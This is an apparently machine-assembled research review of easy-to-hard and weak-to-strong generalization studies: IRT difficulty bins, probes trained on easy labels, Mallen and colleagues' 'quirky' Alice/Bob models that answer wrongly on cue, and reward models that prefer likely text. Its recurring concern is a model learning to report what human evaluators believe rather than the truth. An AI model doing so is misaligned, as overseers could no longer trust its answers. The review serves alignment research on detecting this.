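A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 88% if its ability is 2 units higher and 12% if it is 2 units lower. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took their table from a public leaderboard. It covered six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each: ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). They sorted each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested newer models that hadn't contributed to the difficulty ratings, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

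More elaborate versions of the formula add parameters for guessing or for questions that even the best models miss. Kordi and colleagues rejected these because the extra parameters could explain away difficulty. In one version, questions that no model had answered correctly ended up in the middle bins. (With the simple formula, if every model answers every question, the ranking is the same as sorting the questions by the share of models that got them right.)

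They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, tested each on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with the same model's before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle of the range onward. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made it worse on easy questions. On ARC, training on any bin gave almost no gain. On GSM8K, the Qwen models had moderate transfer, while the Llama models mostly had none.

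Gains were generally largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty. When the gap was large, accuracy could fall below its level before fine-tuning. Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard data alone improves a model consistently across the whole range of difficulty.

### Does the difficulty measure explain the disagreement?

Kordi and colleagues found that, in most of their datasets, human measures of difficulty correlate only weakly and inconsistently with ratings from item response theory. The number of reasoning steps has a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. Answer length has a correlation of 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. If school grade is a poor predictor of difficulty for models, then training on third-grade questions and testing on eighth-grade ones may not measure transfer from easy to hard for the model.

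One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but Kordi and colleagues report that Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got the question wrong and that it is in the hardest bin. An eighth-grade question about how dams affect rivers is in the easiest bin.

But the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their model-based measure. The human measures are only loosely related to one another, but Llama-2's accuracy fell as questions got harder on nearly all of them, so they do capture something that affects model performance.

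The two groups also made different comparisons. In the example with accuracies of 40%, 44% and 45%, Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovers 80% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 4 points. Kordi and colleagues left out cases where a model trains and tests on the same bin, because the questions would be identical, so their results don't show how much a model could have gained from training on hard data. On ARC, the model may have had little left to learn.

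The training also differed. Hase and colleagues mostly showed a base model a few examples, whereas Kordi and colleagues updated every weight of instruction-tuned models. That kind of fine-tuning can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so Kordi and colleagues replaced many of those solutions with correct ones that the models had written. A drop below a model's original accuracy on a distant bin might therefore partly reflect the style of the training answers.

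Sample size matters too. A bin contains about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only 117 for ARC and about 76 for MuSR, where two extra mistakes lower accuracy by more than 2 points. The MMLU-Pro pattern is the most reliable for this reason. (These assessments of the baseline, the training and the sample sizes are inferences.)

One could settle the matter directly by splitting the hardest bin in half, training one model on the first half and another on the easiest bin, and testing both on the second half. This would give the recovery ratio with difficulty measured by item response theory. If the ratio were still near 100%, the baseline would explain most of the disagreement.

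Results from other studies are also mixed. According to Kordi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks, Pikus and colleagues (2025) got the best results from the hardest examples, and Ding and colleagues (2024) found that transfer was best when the training and test difficulties matched. The first two used reinforcement learning and the third used supervised fine-tuning, so the training method may matter as much as the measure.

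The human measures of difficulty are more relevant to the problem of questions becoming too hard for people to label. The question about the rolling ball is easy to label even if most models fail it, so training on it doesn't require easy-to-hard generalization. However, people had labeled every test question in both studies. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people can't label reliably even with great effort, such as unsolved scientific problems.

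### Good transfer without a test for cues

Neither group tested whether its models relied on cues. Hase and colleagues did check whether the examples taught only the task format, by writing trivially simple questions in the same format and using those as examples instead. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same, so they conclude that format alone doesn't explain the transfer. This doesn't rule out cues, because what the models learned beyond the format could include a cue.

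On ARC, the model that learned from easy examples did about as well on hard questions as one that learned from hard examples. If the easy examples had taught it to rely heavily on a cue that fails on hard questions, it should have done worse. High recovery is therefore evidence against such reliance, at least for that model and those questions.

It is no evidence against a cue that works equally well at both levels. Suppose the longer answer is right on 70% of easy questions and 70% of the hard questions in the test. Models trained on either set could use length, score the same and give a recovery of 100%. The cue might then fail on questions that are harder than any in the test. What a human evaluator would believe is a cue of this kind, because people wrote the answer keys for the hard questions too. (This argument is an inference.)

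The choice of difficulty measure can also create a cue. Hase and colleagues did not use answer length as a difficulty measure for StrategyQA because it would have separated the "no" answers (two letters) from the "yes" answers (three letters). In this extreme case of selection by difficulty, every easy question would have had the answer "no", and a model that learned to answer "no" would have gotten every hard question wrong.

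Item response theory has a subtler version of this problem, since questions on which a widely shared shortcut fails end up in the hardest bins. Poor transfer to those bins could then mean that training on easy questions reinforced the shortcut. It could equally mean that the model lacked the skill, or that the answer key was wrong, since a question with a wrong key also looks hard when good models get it "wrong". (This is an inference, since Kordi and colleagues didn't separate these cases.)

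### A professor's opinion, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues tested a probe on hard items containing a feature that may be more salient than truth. They trained the probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for simple statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to GSM8K solutions. Each test item showed one right and one wrong solution and claimed that the first was more correct. The probe had to judge whether the claim was true.

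They also tested methods that use no correct labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its opposite get confident, opposite scores, a property that truth is expected to have. Others prompted the model directly or gave it examples it had labeled itself.

The researchers then modified the items in one of three ways. They added a remark that a professor had given the answer found in one of the two solutions, filled one solution with extra exclamation points, question marks and periods, or rewrote one solution in the past or future tense. They picked the solution at random each time, so none of these features was related to correctness.

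| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Tense | Within 2 points |

The paper plots the easy-to-hard probe's accuracy but doesn't give numbers for the drops. It reports that all methods are less accurate when a highly salient feature is present. In preliminary runs, adding more sets of simple statements to the probe's training data made little difference.

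A method that always sided with the professor would score 50%. Suppose a method normally gets 80% right, and sides with the professor on a random third of the items. Its accuracy falls to 70%, so a drop of 10 points can mean that the added remark decides a large share of the answers. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

This isn't a cue that the probe learned from easy labels, because the number comparisons contained no professors. The easy data simply didn't determine how the probe should respond to one. The situation resembles the classifier that had only seen answers with zero or one heading and then met one with three. By contrast, a cue that matched the easy labels would give training a positive reason to use it, so the drops might be larger. (Both comparisons are inferences.)

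Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement did the most harm because it is the most salient feature. Another explanation is that a professor's opinion is normally good evidence. The model had to judge the solutions without writing out any reasoning, and someone who can't check a calculation might sensibly trust a professor. Extra exclamation points provide no such evidence. A version with an equally prominent remark from someone who knows no math would help separate the two explanations. (This alternative is an inference.)

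### Political leaning against accuracy

Canavan and colleagues also used LIAR, a collection of political statements that a fact-checking website had rated. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for whether it is left-wing, and the two are uncorrelated. They prompted the model for one label or the other.

When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. But when it asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still matched the leaning labels better, except for some that combine many probes. So a probe trained to tell whether one number is larger than another sorted political statements more by leaning than by accuracy.

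Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, most methods matched the labels for toxicity about as well as or better than the labels for sexual explicitness.

These results fit the earlier finding that probes follow the feature with the larger effect on the activations. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the political claims are true. If it has little information about accuracy, even a weak trace of political leaning would be enough to dominate. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can report the wrong feature without warning, but it is less informative about what they would do if the model knew the answers well. (The second point is an inference.)

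### Combining easy labels with unlabeled hard items

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of combining unlabeled hard items with labeled easy ones. The hard items can show which features stand out in the hard data, and the labeled easy items can help rule out the wrong features.

The simpler way was to train a single probe on two objectives at once: getting the easy labels right and meeting the consistency requirement of CCS on the hard items. The other was to start with 128 or 256 candidate directions, either random or taken from the main patterns of variation in the hard data. The researchers gave each candidate a weight that grew with its score on the easy items, then added up their predictions. With their settings, a candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy items counted about seven times as much as one with 0.7. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher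 score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.)

The combinations sometimes did better than the separate methods, and those built from the main patterns of variation were the exception on the political statements. None was reliable across the tests. This is what we'd expect if the easy labels don't distinguish truth from its rivals. A direction that mixes truth with deference to professors can score perfectly on number comparisons, because no professor appears in them. (The explanation is an inference.)

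A further test mixed math solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. A good method would have given the opinions middling scores. Confidence would therefore give a developer little help in deciding which hard answers to trust.

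Canavan and colleagues didn't fine-tune models on the easy labels. Their results may not apply to fine-tuned models, which can rely on different features than probes do, as the experiment with 37 features showed.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models, which answer truthfully if the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors if it contains the name Bob. They fine-tuned each of eight models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

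Bob's errors follow a wrong but fairly plausible heuristic. In the addition task, he accepts a total if it equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, such as 37 + 45 = 92. In natural language inference, his answer depends only on whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, one of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in crowd workers' sentences. He judges whether a city is a state or regional capital by whether it is the largest city in that state or region.

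The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy items and applies it to Bob's hard ones. The measure of difficulty varies by dataset. A question about a city counts as harder if the city is smaller, and a question about a book's author counts as harder if the book has fewer ratings on Goodreads. In several text datasets, an item counts as harder if language models from the Pythia family do worse on it. Six of the eight fine-tuned models belong to that family.

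In this experiment, what the model is about to output is nearly a perfect cue, because it matches the correct label on Alice's items and stops doing so on Bob's. A probe could have learned to detect it instead of the truth. (Treating the output as a cue in this sense is an inference.)

The probes mostly detected the truth. On Bob's hard items, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the correct answer, and a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy items reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. Without any restriction by difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. So the change in difficulty seems to lower performance, but much less than we'd expect if the probe had learned to detect the output.

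The best method recovered 92% of the gap for judging the sentiment of reviews and 81% for addition, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. Recovery tended to be higher for more capable models.

The choice of layer for the probe made a large difference. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of its best above-chance score on the training distribution, a rule that needs no labels for hard items.

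However, ordinary supervised probes that did equally well on Alice's easy items could differ greatly on Bob's hard ones, so a probe's score on easy items was a poor guide to what it had learned. Two unsupervised methods, one of them CCS, were more predictable and rarely followed the model's output, but they were less accurate overall. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy items, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the items, even though these included the hard Bob items they were tested on.

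The researchers could also detect when the model was answering as Bob by recording the normal range of the probes' outputs on Alice's easy items and flagging unusual outputs. With the best probes, this distinguished Bob's hard items from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. Such a warning could be useful even if nobody knows the correct answer.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the test on recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. Probes trained on Alice's easy items reached an AUROC above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones. The unsupervised methods again did worse when trained on all the data. The original result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the transformer design that most language models use.

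In the human simulator problem, the human evaluator judges easy items correctly, so the easy labels fit both a probe that detects truth and one that detects what the evaluator would believe. The quirky models differ because Bob is wrong on easy items as well as hard ones. For example, the easy claim 37 + 45 = 92 has the label "false" in Alice's data, although Bob would call it true. The easy labels therefore rule out a probe that detects what Bob would believe.

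The models also had an advantage that real ones may lack. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned them on correct answers in Alice's contexts, apparently including hard items, which may have given them a clearer representation of the truth than they'd otherwise have had. A closer test would use a Bob who is right on every easy item and wrong only on hard ones, and would withhold the correct answers to the hard items during fine-tuning. (This critique and the proposed test are inferences.)

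### Reward models that prefer likely text

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of training and test data. The models chose which of two responses followed the instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. For one pair, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B on easy Raven matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, and it scored 75% on significantly harder ones.

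The same model looked even better when it was fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming problems and tested on questions about US history, where it scored 84%. But Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models tended to rate responses higher when they had low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text high probability. Good answers often have low perplexity too, so this tendency partly explains the high scores.

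The researchers wrote test items on which following instructions conflicts with sounding like ordinary human text, so that they could separate the two. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 for doing so. A person in a story might well answer in capitals to get the money, but that would violate the instruction. Reward models trained on standard instructions often failed on these items. They also tended to prefer responses that imitated human cognitive biases.

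This setup comes closer to testing truth against human belief than the quirky models do. The training labels fit both "choose the response that follows the instruction" and "choose the response that a typical person would write", but the two rules give different answers on the test items. Those items needn't be harder to label, though, since anyone can see, for example, that "DOG" is in capitals.

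Clymer and colleagues also tried to distinguish a failure to learn the intended behavior from a lack of ability. Let S be a model's accuracy on the test data after training on the original data, and T its accuracy after training on the same kind of data as the test. S/T is then the share of the model's ability that the original training brought out. For some tests where a cue such as flattery of the user could inflate T, they measured T on a version without the cue.

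They also report (S − Z)/T, where Z is the accuracy from always choosing the lower-perplexity response. If S is 84%, and we use invented values of 80% for Z and 90% for T, the original training brought out 93% of the model's ability (S/T), but only 4% after subtracting the perplexity cue's accuracy. The recovery ratio of Hase and colleagues subtracts the accuracy of an untrained model, which may remove some such cues, but they didn't measure any particular one.

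The researchers collected 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark. Methods that work with a model's internal representations did better on average than ordinary fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 tests they did about as well as guessing or worse. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

### Separating truth from shared mistakes

To test whether easy labels teach truth or human belief, researchers need questions that people confidently get wrong but that researchers can answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues describe an approach called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge than they have, and experts check the results.

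Sandwiching could be adapted to this purpose. Researchers would ask ordinary people a large set of four-option questions. The easy items would be the questions that nearly everyone gets right, and the hard items would be those on which most people give the same wrong answer but experts know the right one. Researchers would fine-tune a model on the easy items, where truth and popular belief agree, and test it on the hard ones.

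The model's errors would help distinguish the explanations. A model that learned to report the truth would give the experts' answers, while one that learned to report popular belief would give the common wrong answer. A model that didn't know and guessed would give the common wrong answer about 25% of the time. To check that the model had the relevant knowledge, the researchers could train a second copy on some of the hard questions with the experts' labels and test it on the rest.

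Even a good result would come from an easier version of the problem, since pretraining text probably corrects the mistakes that experts know about but not the ones they share. (The design and this limitation are inferences.)

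## Weak teachers labeling harder items

A weak model trained on easy items can also label hard ones, though not always correctly. In weak-to-strong training, a weak teacher learns from labeled items and then labels a new set. A strong student then trains only on the teacher's labels. If the teacher has learned a misleading cue, the student may learn it from those labels.

How well the student learns the rule depends on which items the teacher labels. Suppose the teacher always follows a cue that is right on 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. If it labels 1,000 new easy items, its labels match the cue on all 1,000 and the rule on 900, so a student that finds the rule much easier to use might still learn it. If it labels 1,000 hard items, its labels match the rule on only 500, which gives the student no reason to use the rule. Items where the rule and the cue disagree are the most useful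 when labeled correctly, but the most harmful when this teacher labels them.

### A model with three minority shares

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyze a mathematical version of this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They divide items into a majority and a minority. For example, most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a cow in a desert belongs to the minority.

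The label is a number, y = z · β + ε. The rule feature z is a list of d independent standard normal values, β contains fixed weights, and ε is label noise with variance σ_y². A separate group feature indicates whether an item is typical. It averages 0 in the majority and μ in the minority, with variance σ² in each direction.

The teacher's and student's representations both contain z and the products of z with individual group features, with p_T − 1 such products for the teacher and p_S − 1 for the student, where p_S is at most p_T. These products act like cues. For example, if we code the animal as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background as +1 if it is typical for that animal and −1 if not, their product is +1 for a pasture and −1 for a desert.

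Three minority shares matter: η_ℓ in the teacher's labeled items, η_u in the items it labels for the student, and η_t in the test set. When there is a lot of data, Liu and colleagues derive these average squared errors, not counting the label noise that no model can avoid:

Teacher: σ_y²γ · [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² |μ_T|²/σ²]

Student: σ_y²γ · [p_TS + |(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S|²/σ²] + R

- γ is d divided by the number of labeled items.
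- μ_T and μ_S are the difference between the two groups' averages, as it appears in the teacher's and the student's group features.
- Ξ is a matrix that measures how similar the teacher's and the student's group features are. It is zero if they are unrelated.
- p_TS is 1 plus the sum of the squared entries of Ξ, so it lies between 1 and p_S.
- R = σ_y²γν · (p_T − p_TS) · [p_S + (η_t − η_u)² |μ_S|²/σ²], where ν is d divided by the number of items the teacher labels.

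The first term in each bracket comes from label noise, and the second is the cue-related error. R becomes negligible if the teacher labels enough items.

The student's cue-related error is easiest to understand when the group features are unrelated. The teacher's estimate of β is most reliable at the labeled set's mix of majority and minority, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data. The student can't reproduce the teacher's products, so it learns the teacher's estimate averaged over the new items. If the new items have the same mix, this average falls where the teacher is most reliable.

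At the other extreme, where the two models have identical group features, the student's error equals the teacher's no matter what the new items are.

In this model, more teacher labels always reduce R, but this isn't true in general. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model. The student does better than the teacher only for an intermediate number of teacher-labeled items, because it gets too little signal from fewer items and inherits the teacher's noise when there are more.

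### The failure case

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the student does worse than its teacher. The minority makes up 40% of the labeled items, 10% of the items the teacher labels, and half of the test set. The group features are unrelated, so Ξ = 0 and p_TS = 1. Write m for |μ_T|²/σ², the squared distance between the groups in standard deviations. Leaving out the shared factor σ_y²γ, the errors are

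Teacher: p_T + (0.5 − 0.4)²m = p_T + 0.01m

Student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²m = 1 + 0.09m, plus the contribution of R.

The student has a higher error than the teacher whenever m exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1). With p_T = 2, this happens when the groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The teacher's error is 2.1 and the student's is 1.9 at m = 10, but they are 2.2 and 2.8 at m = 20. Adding more teacher-labeled items can't fix this, because it reduces only R.

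### An easy-to-hard reading

We can treat the minority as the items on which the cue fails. (This reading is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss easy and hard items.) Suppose the cue fails on 10% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. The teacher trains on easy items, so η_ℓ = 0.1, and the test set is balanced, like the hard items, so η_t = 0.5. The group features are again unrelated, and the teacher labels enough items for R to be negligible:

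| Model | Cue-related error | Total error if p_T = 3 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16m | 4.6 |
| Student, if the teacher labels hard items | 0.16m | 2.6 |
| Student, if the teacher labels items like the easy ones | 0 | 1.0 |

When a weak teacher labels hard items, the student's cue-related error stays at the teacher's level, although the student does better overall because it inherits less of the label noise. Having the teacher label more items like the easy ones removes the student's cue-related error, even on hard test items.

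However, a step in the paper's proof that affects these figures appears to be wrong. The paper defines each item as belonging to either the majority or the minority. Suppose the minority is 10% of items, and a single group feature has variance 1 within each group, with mean 0 in the majority and 10 in the minority. Its average square is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11. This matches the correct formula, σ² + ημ², but the proof uses σ² + η²μ², which gives 2.

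The correction can be worked out for the simplest case, in which the group features are unrelated, the student's show no difference between the groups, and there is plenty of data of both kinds. In the failure example, the student's error becomes 1 + 0.09m/(1 + 0.24m). This never exceeds 1.375, while the teacher's error is always at least 2, so the student no longer does worse. In the easy-to-hard reading, labeling hard items leaves half of the teacher's cue-related error instead of all of it, and labeling items like the easy ones still removes it. So the advice survives, but the failure does not, at least in this case. (The recalculation is an inference from the paper's definitions.)

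The model also leaves out much of the easy-to-hard problem. It is linear, its only spurious correlation is the imbalance between the groups, and it doesn't include difficulty. The teacher extracts the rule feature equally well from every item, whereas a real teacher would presumably extract it less well from hard ones. The model's student also doesn't need hard items to learn how to solve them. In practice, a developer who had the teacher label only easy items might avoid the cue but end up with a student that can't do long problems.

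*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) states a related assumption in a theory of distillation, in which a student also learns from a teacher's outputs. It assumes that the teacher's sensitivity to surface features is unrelated to how far the student is from the right prediction on an item. The paper notes that this would fail if harder items systematically had more spurious surface features. Cues that depend on difficulty could well violate the assumption in this way.

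The model doesn't cover a perfect cue either. The group features vary within each group, so the teacher would learn the rule from unlimited labels even if none were for minority items. But when the cue is what a human evaluator would believe, even unlimited easy labels fit both the cue and the rule.

### Four image datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions with five pretrained image models, which they paired as teachers and students. They froze the models and trained only a classifier on top of each. The teacher trained on balanced data in one set of runs and, in the other, on data with the dataset's original minority share, which biased it toward the cue. In each set, they kept the teacher's training data fixed and varied the minority share of the images it labeled.

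The gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, measured here on a balanced test set. The last two columns count the model pairs for which the gain changed as predicted when the share of minority images increased:

| Dataset | Correlated attributes | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: gain rose | Biased teacher: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
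| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the last column, most students became less accurate when the set of images was more balanced, because a biased teacher had labeled the images. This is surprising because balanced data usually helps a model avoid relying on a misleading cue.

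The results fit the theory's main prediction, that the gain shrinks as the labeled and unlabeled shares move apart. But a simpler explanation fits them too. A biased teacher makes most of its mistakes on minority images, so adding more of them adds wrong labels that agree with the cue. A balanced teacher labels them better, so adding them helps. The experiments therefore support the advice about which items to label more than they support the exact formula. (This assessment is an inference.)

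### Retraining on confident items

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which items belong to the minority:

1. Train the student on all of the teacher's labels.
2. Keep only the items on which the student is most confident, for example the top 40%.
3. Retrain the student on those items and the teacher's labels, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less.

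That loss is (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability the student gives the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. When P is 0.01 and q is 0.7, this loss is about 1.4, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy. A few wrong labels therefore influence the student less.

The researchers tested the remedy where the two shares differed most. These are the average relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, in percent, so going from 60% accuracy to 66% counts as 10:

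| Dataset | Balanced teacher, imbalanced new images: average accuracy | Same: worst group | Biased teacher, balanced new images: average accuracy | Same: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| BFFHQ | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| BG-COCO | 10.5 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2 | – | 11.2 | – |

(ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.) Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons and fell by 1.4%, 3.1% and 3.5% in the other three. Those three all used MAE, one of the five image models, with a biased teacher and balanced new images. On Waterbirds, the remedy also improved accuracy more than the added confidence term from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* did.

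With a biased teacher, selecting confident items matters more than changing the loss function. On Waterbirds, using all the images rather than only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0. The confident items came almost entirely from the majority, and the teacher had labeled nearly all of them correctly. In the easy-to-hard reading, the remedy discards the items on which the cue fails and retrains the student on those that resemble easy ones.

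This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the evidence against the cue. If the rule and the cue agree on every remaining item, the student is back to the thousand easy sums whose labels fit both. (This is an inference.)

The remedy would also be difficult to apply to hard items. The researchers searched over q and the fraction of items to keep, and when they needed a validation set, they took it from balanced data with correct labels, which developers don't have for hard items. When the teacher was biased and the new images were balanced, the researchers also limited the fraction to at most 60%, but a developer may not know which situation applies.

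### Items with both an easy and a hard pattern

In Liu and colleagues' model, the teacher could represent the right answer and lacked only data. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask how a student could learn some of the relevant features from the labels of a teacher that can't use those features at all.

Suppose a small model recognizes spam by words like "lottery", while a larger one can also recognize manipulative phrasing. Some spam contains both. The small model labels those emails correctly because of the words, and the larger model can learn from them that manipulative phrasing indicates spam. It can then catch spam that contains no telltale words. (The example is invented.)

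Shin and colleagues call items with both an easy and a hard pattern overlap items. They assume that the teacher's error rate is much lower on items with an easy pattern than on items with only a hard one. The labels on hard-only items are then too unreliable to teach the hard pattern, so learning it depends on the number of overlap items. A set of 10,000 teacher-labeled emails with 500 overlap items provides only 500 useful examples of the hard pattern.

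They also prove a limit on the student's error on the hard-only items of each class. If the teacher's error rate there is e, the student's is at most

a + e − 2ce(1 − b − r).

Here a is the share of hard-only items on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Among overlap items that the teacher labeled correctly, b is the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and r is the share on which the student's answer changes too often between similar items. The constant c measures how well similarity connects the teacher's mistakes on hard-only items to its correct labels on overlap items. For example, if the teacher is wrong on 50% of hard-only items (e = 0.5), and a = 0.45, b = r = 0.05 and c = 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 23% of them. The theorem also requires the student to agree with the teacher on enough of the overlap items.

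To find overlap items, the researchers first set aside items on which the teacher has low confidence, treating them as hard-only. They then search the rest for items with features similar to those of the hard-only group. They tested this on 19 datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, training only probes. In general, the student's advantage over the teacher increased with the share of overlap items. The student could do worse than its teacher when there were too few, and it approached the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels when there were enough.

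In a simulation where the teacher couldn't see the hard pattern, most of the improvement was on hard-only items, as the theory predicts. The evidence from real datasets is weaker. Shin and colleagues explain poor results by too few overlap items or by errors in detecting them, and without knowing the true patterns it is hard to show that neither applies. (This criticism is an inference.)

Overlap also requires the patterns to occur together. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds in a theory of linear regression that a teacher's blind spots put a ceiling on the student, which discards information it could have learned in order to match the teacher. Overlap items offer a way around a blind spot only because labels based on the easy pattern also carry information about the hard one. (The comparison is an inference.)

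There is an important difference between an easy pattern that is missing from hard items and a cue that is present and misleading. If spam without telltale words makes the teacher unsure, the detection method can set it aside. But if a legitimate email from a state lottery contains the word "lottery", the teacher may label it spam with high confidence. The student has learned from the overlap items that both the word and the phrasing indicate spam, and nothing in those labels shows which to trust when they conflict. The mechanism can therefore add the rule to what the student knows without removing the cue. (This application to cues is an inference.)

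A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes may not keep doing so. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze convolutional networks trained on signals of varying difficulty. When data is abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can reduce its accuracy. Training therefore has to stop at the right time, which is hard to judge without reliable labels.

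### Features the student already has

The student may already have learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the teacher's labels would only have to indicate which feature to use. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a version of this in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for two-layer networks that learn to predict a reward.

The reward in their model is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input space. In pretraining, the student has learned a small subspace that contains the direction for the target task, but not the direction itself. The teacher specializes in that task and has nearly found the direction. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the subspace, gets the teacher's score for each, and trains on a transformed version of the scores.

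If the subspace has s dimensions, the student needs on the order of s^1.5 inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the total number of input dimensions. One simulation used 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace. Within 10,000 steps, suitably initialized neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for another task kept their alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction.

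Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels was much slower in the same simulation and made the other task's neurons drift toward the target direction. But the fine-tuning used inputs from the whole space and didn't transform the labels, so the comparison doesn't show that a weak teacher's labels are better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that other methods could probably avoid the forgetting. They don't analyze how the network's second layer learns, and their proof covers only a particular kind of reward function.

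The student surpasses its teacher only in that it learns the target task while keeping other abilities the teacher never had. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's direction is more accurate than the teacher's. It also requires the teacher's errors to be small, so it doesn't cover a teacher that relies heavily on a cue.

The subspace could still filter out a small error. Suppose the teacher's direction is mostly the rule, with a little length mixed in. If pretraining has put length outside the task's subspace, inputs from that subspace don't vary in length, and the teacher's scores can't teach the student to use it. If truth and human belief both lie inside the subspace, the inputs vary in both, and the student can learn the teacher's mixture of the two. Whether pretraining separates them is the identifiability question again, and Awano and Suzuki assume a suitable subspace from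 the start. (This application to cues is an inference.)
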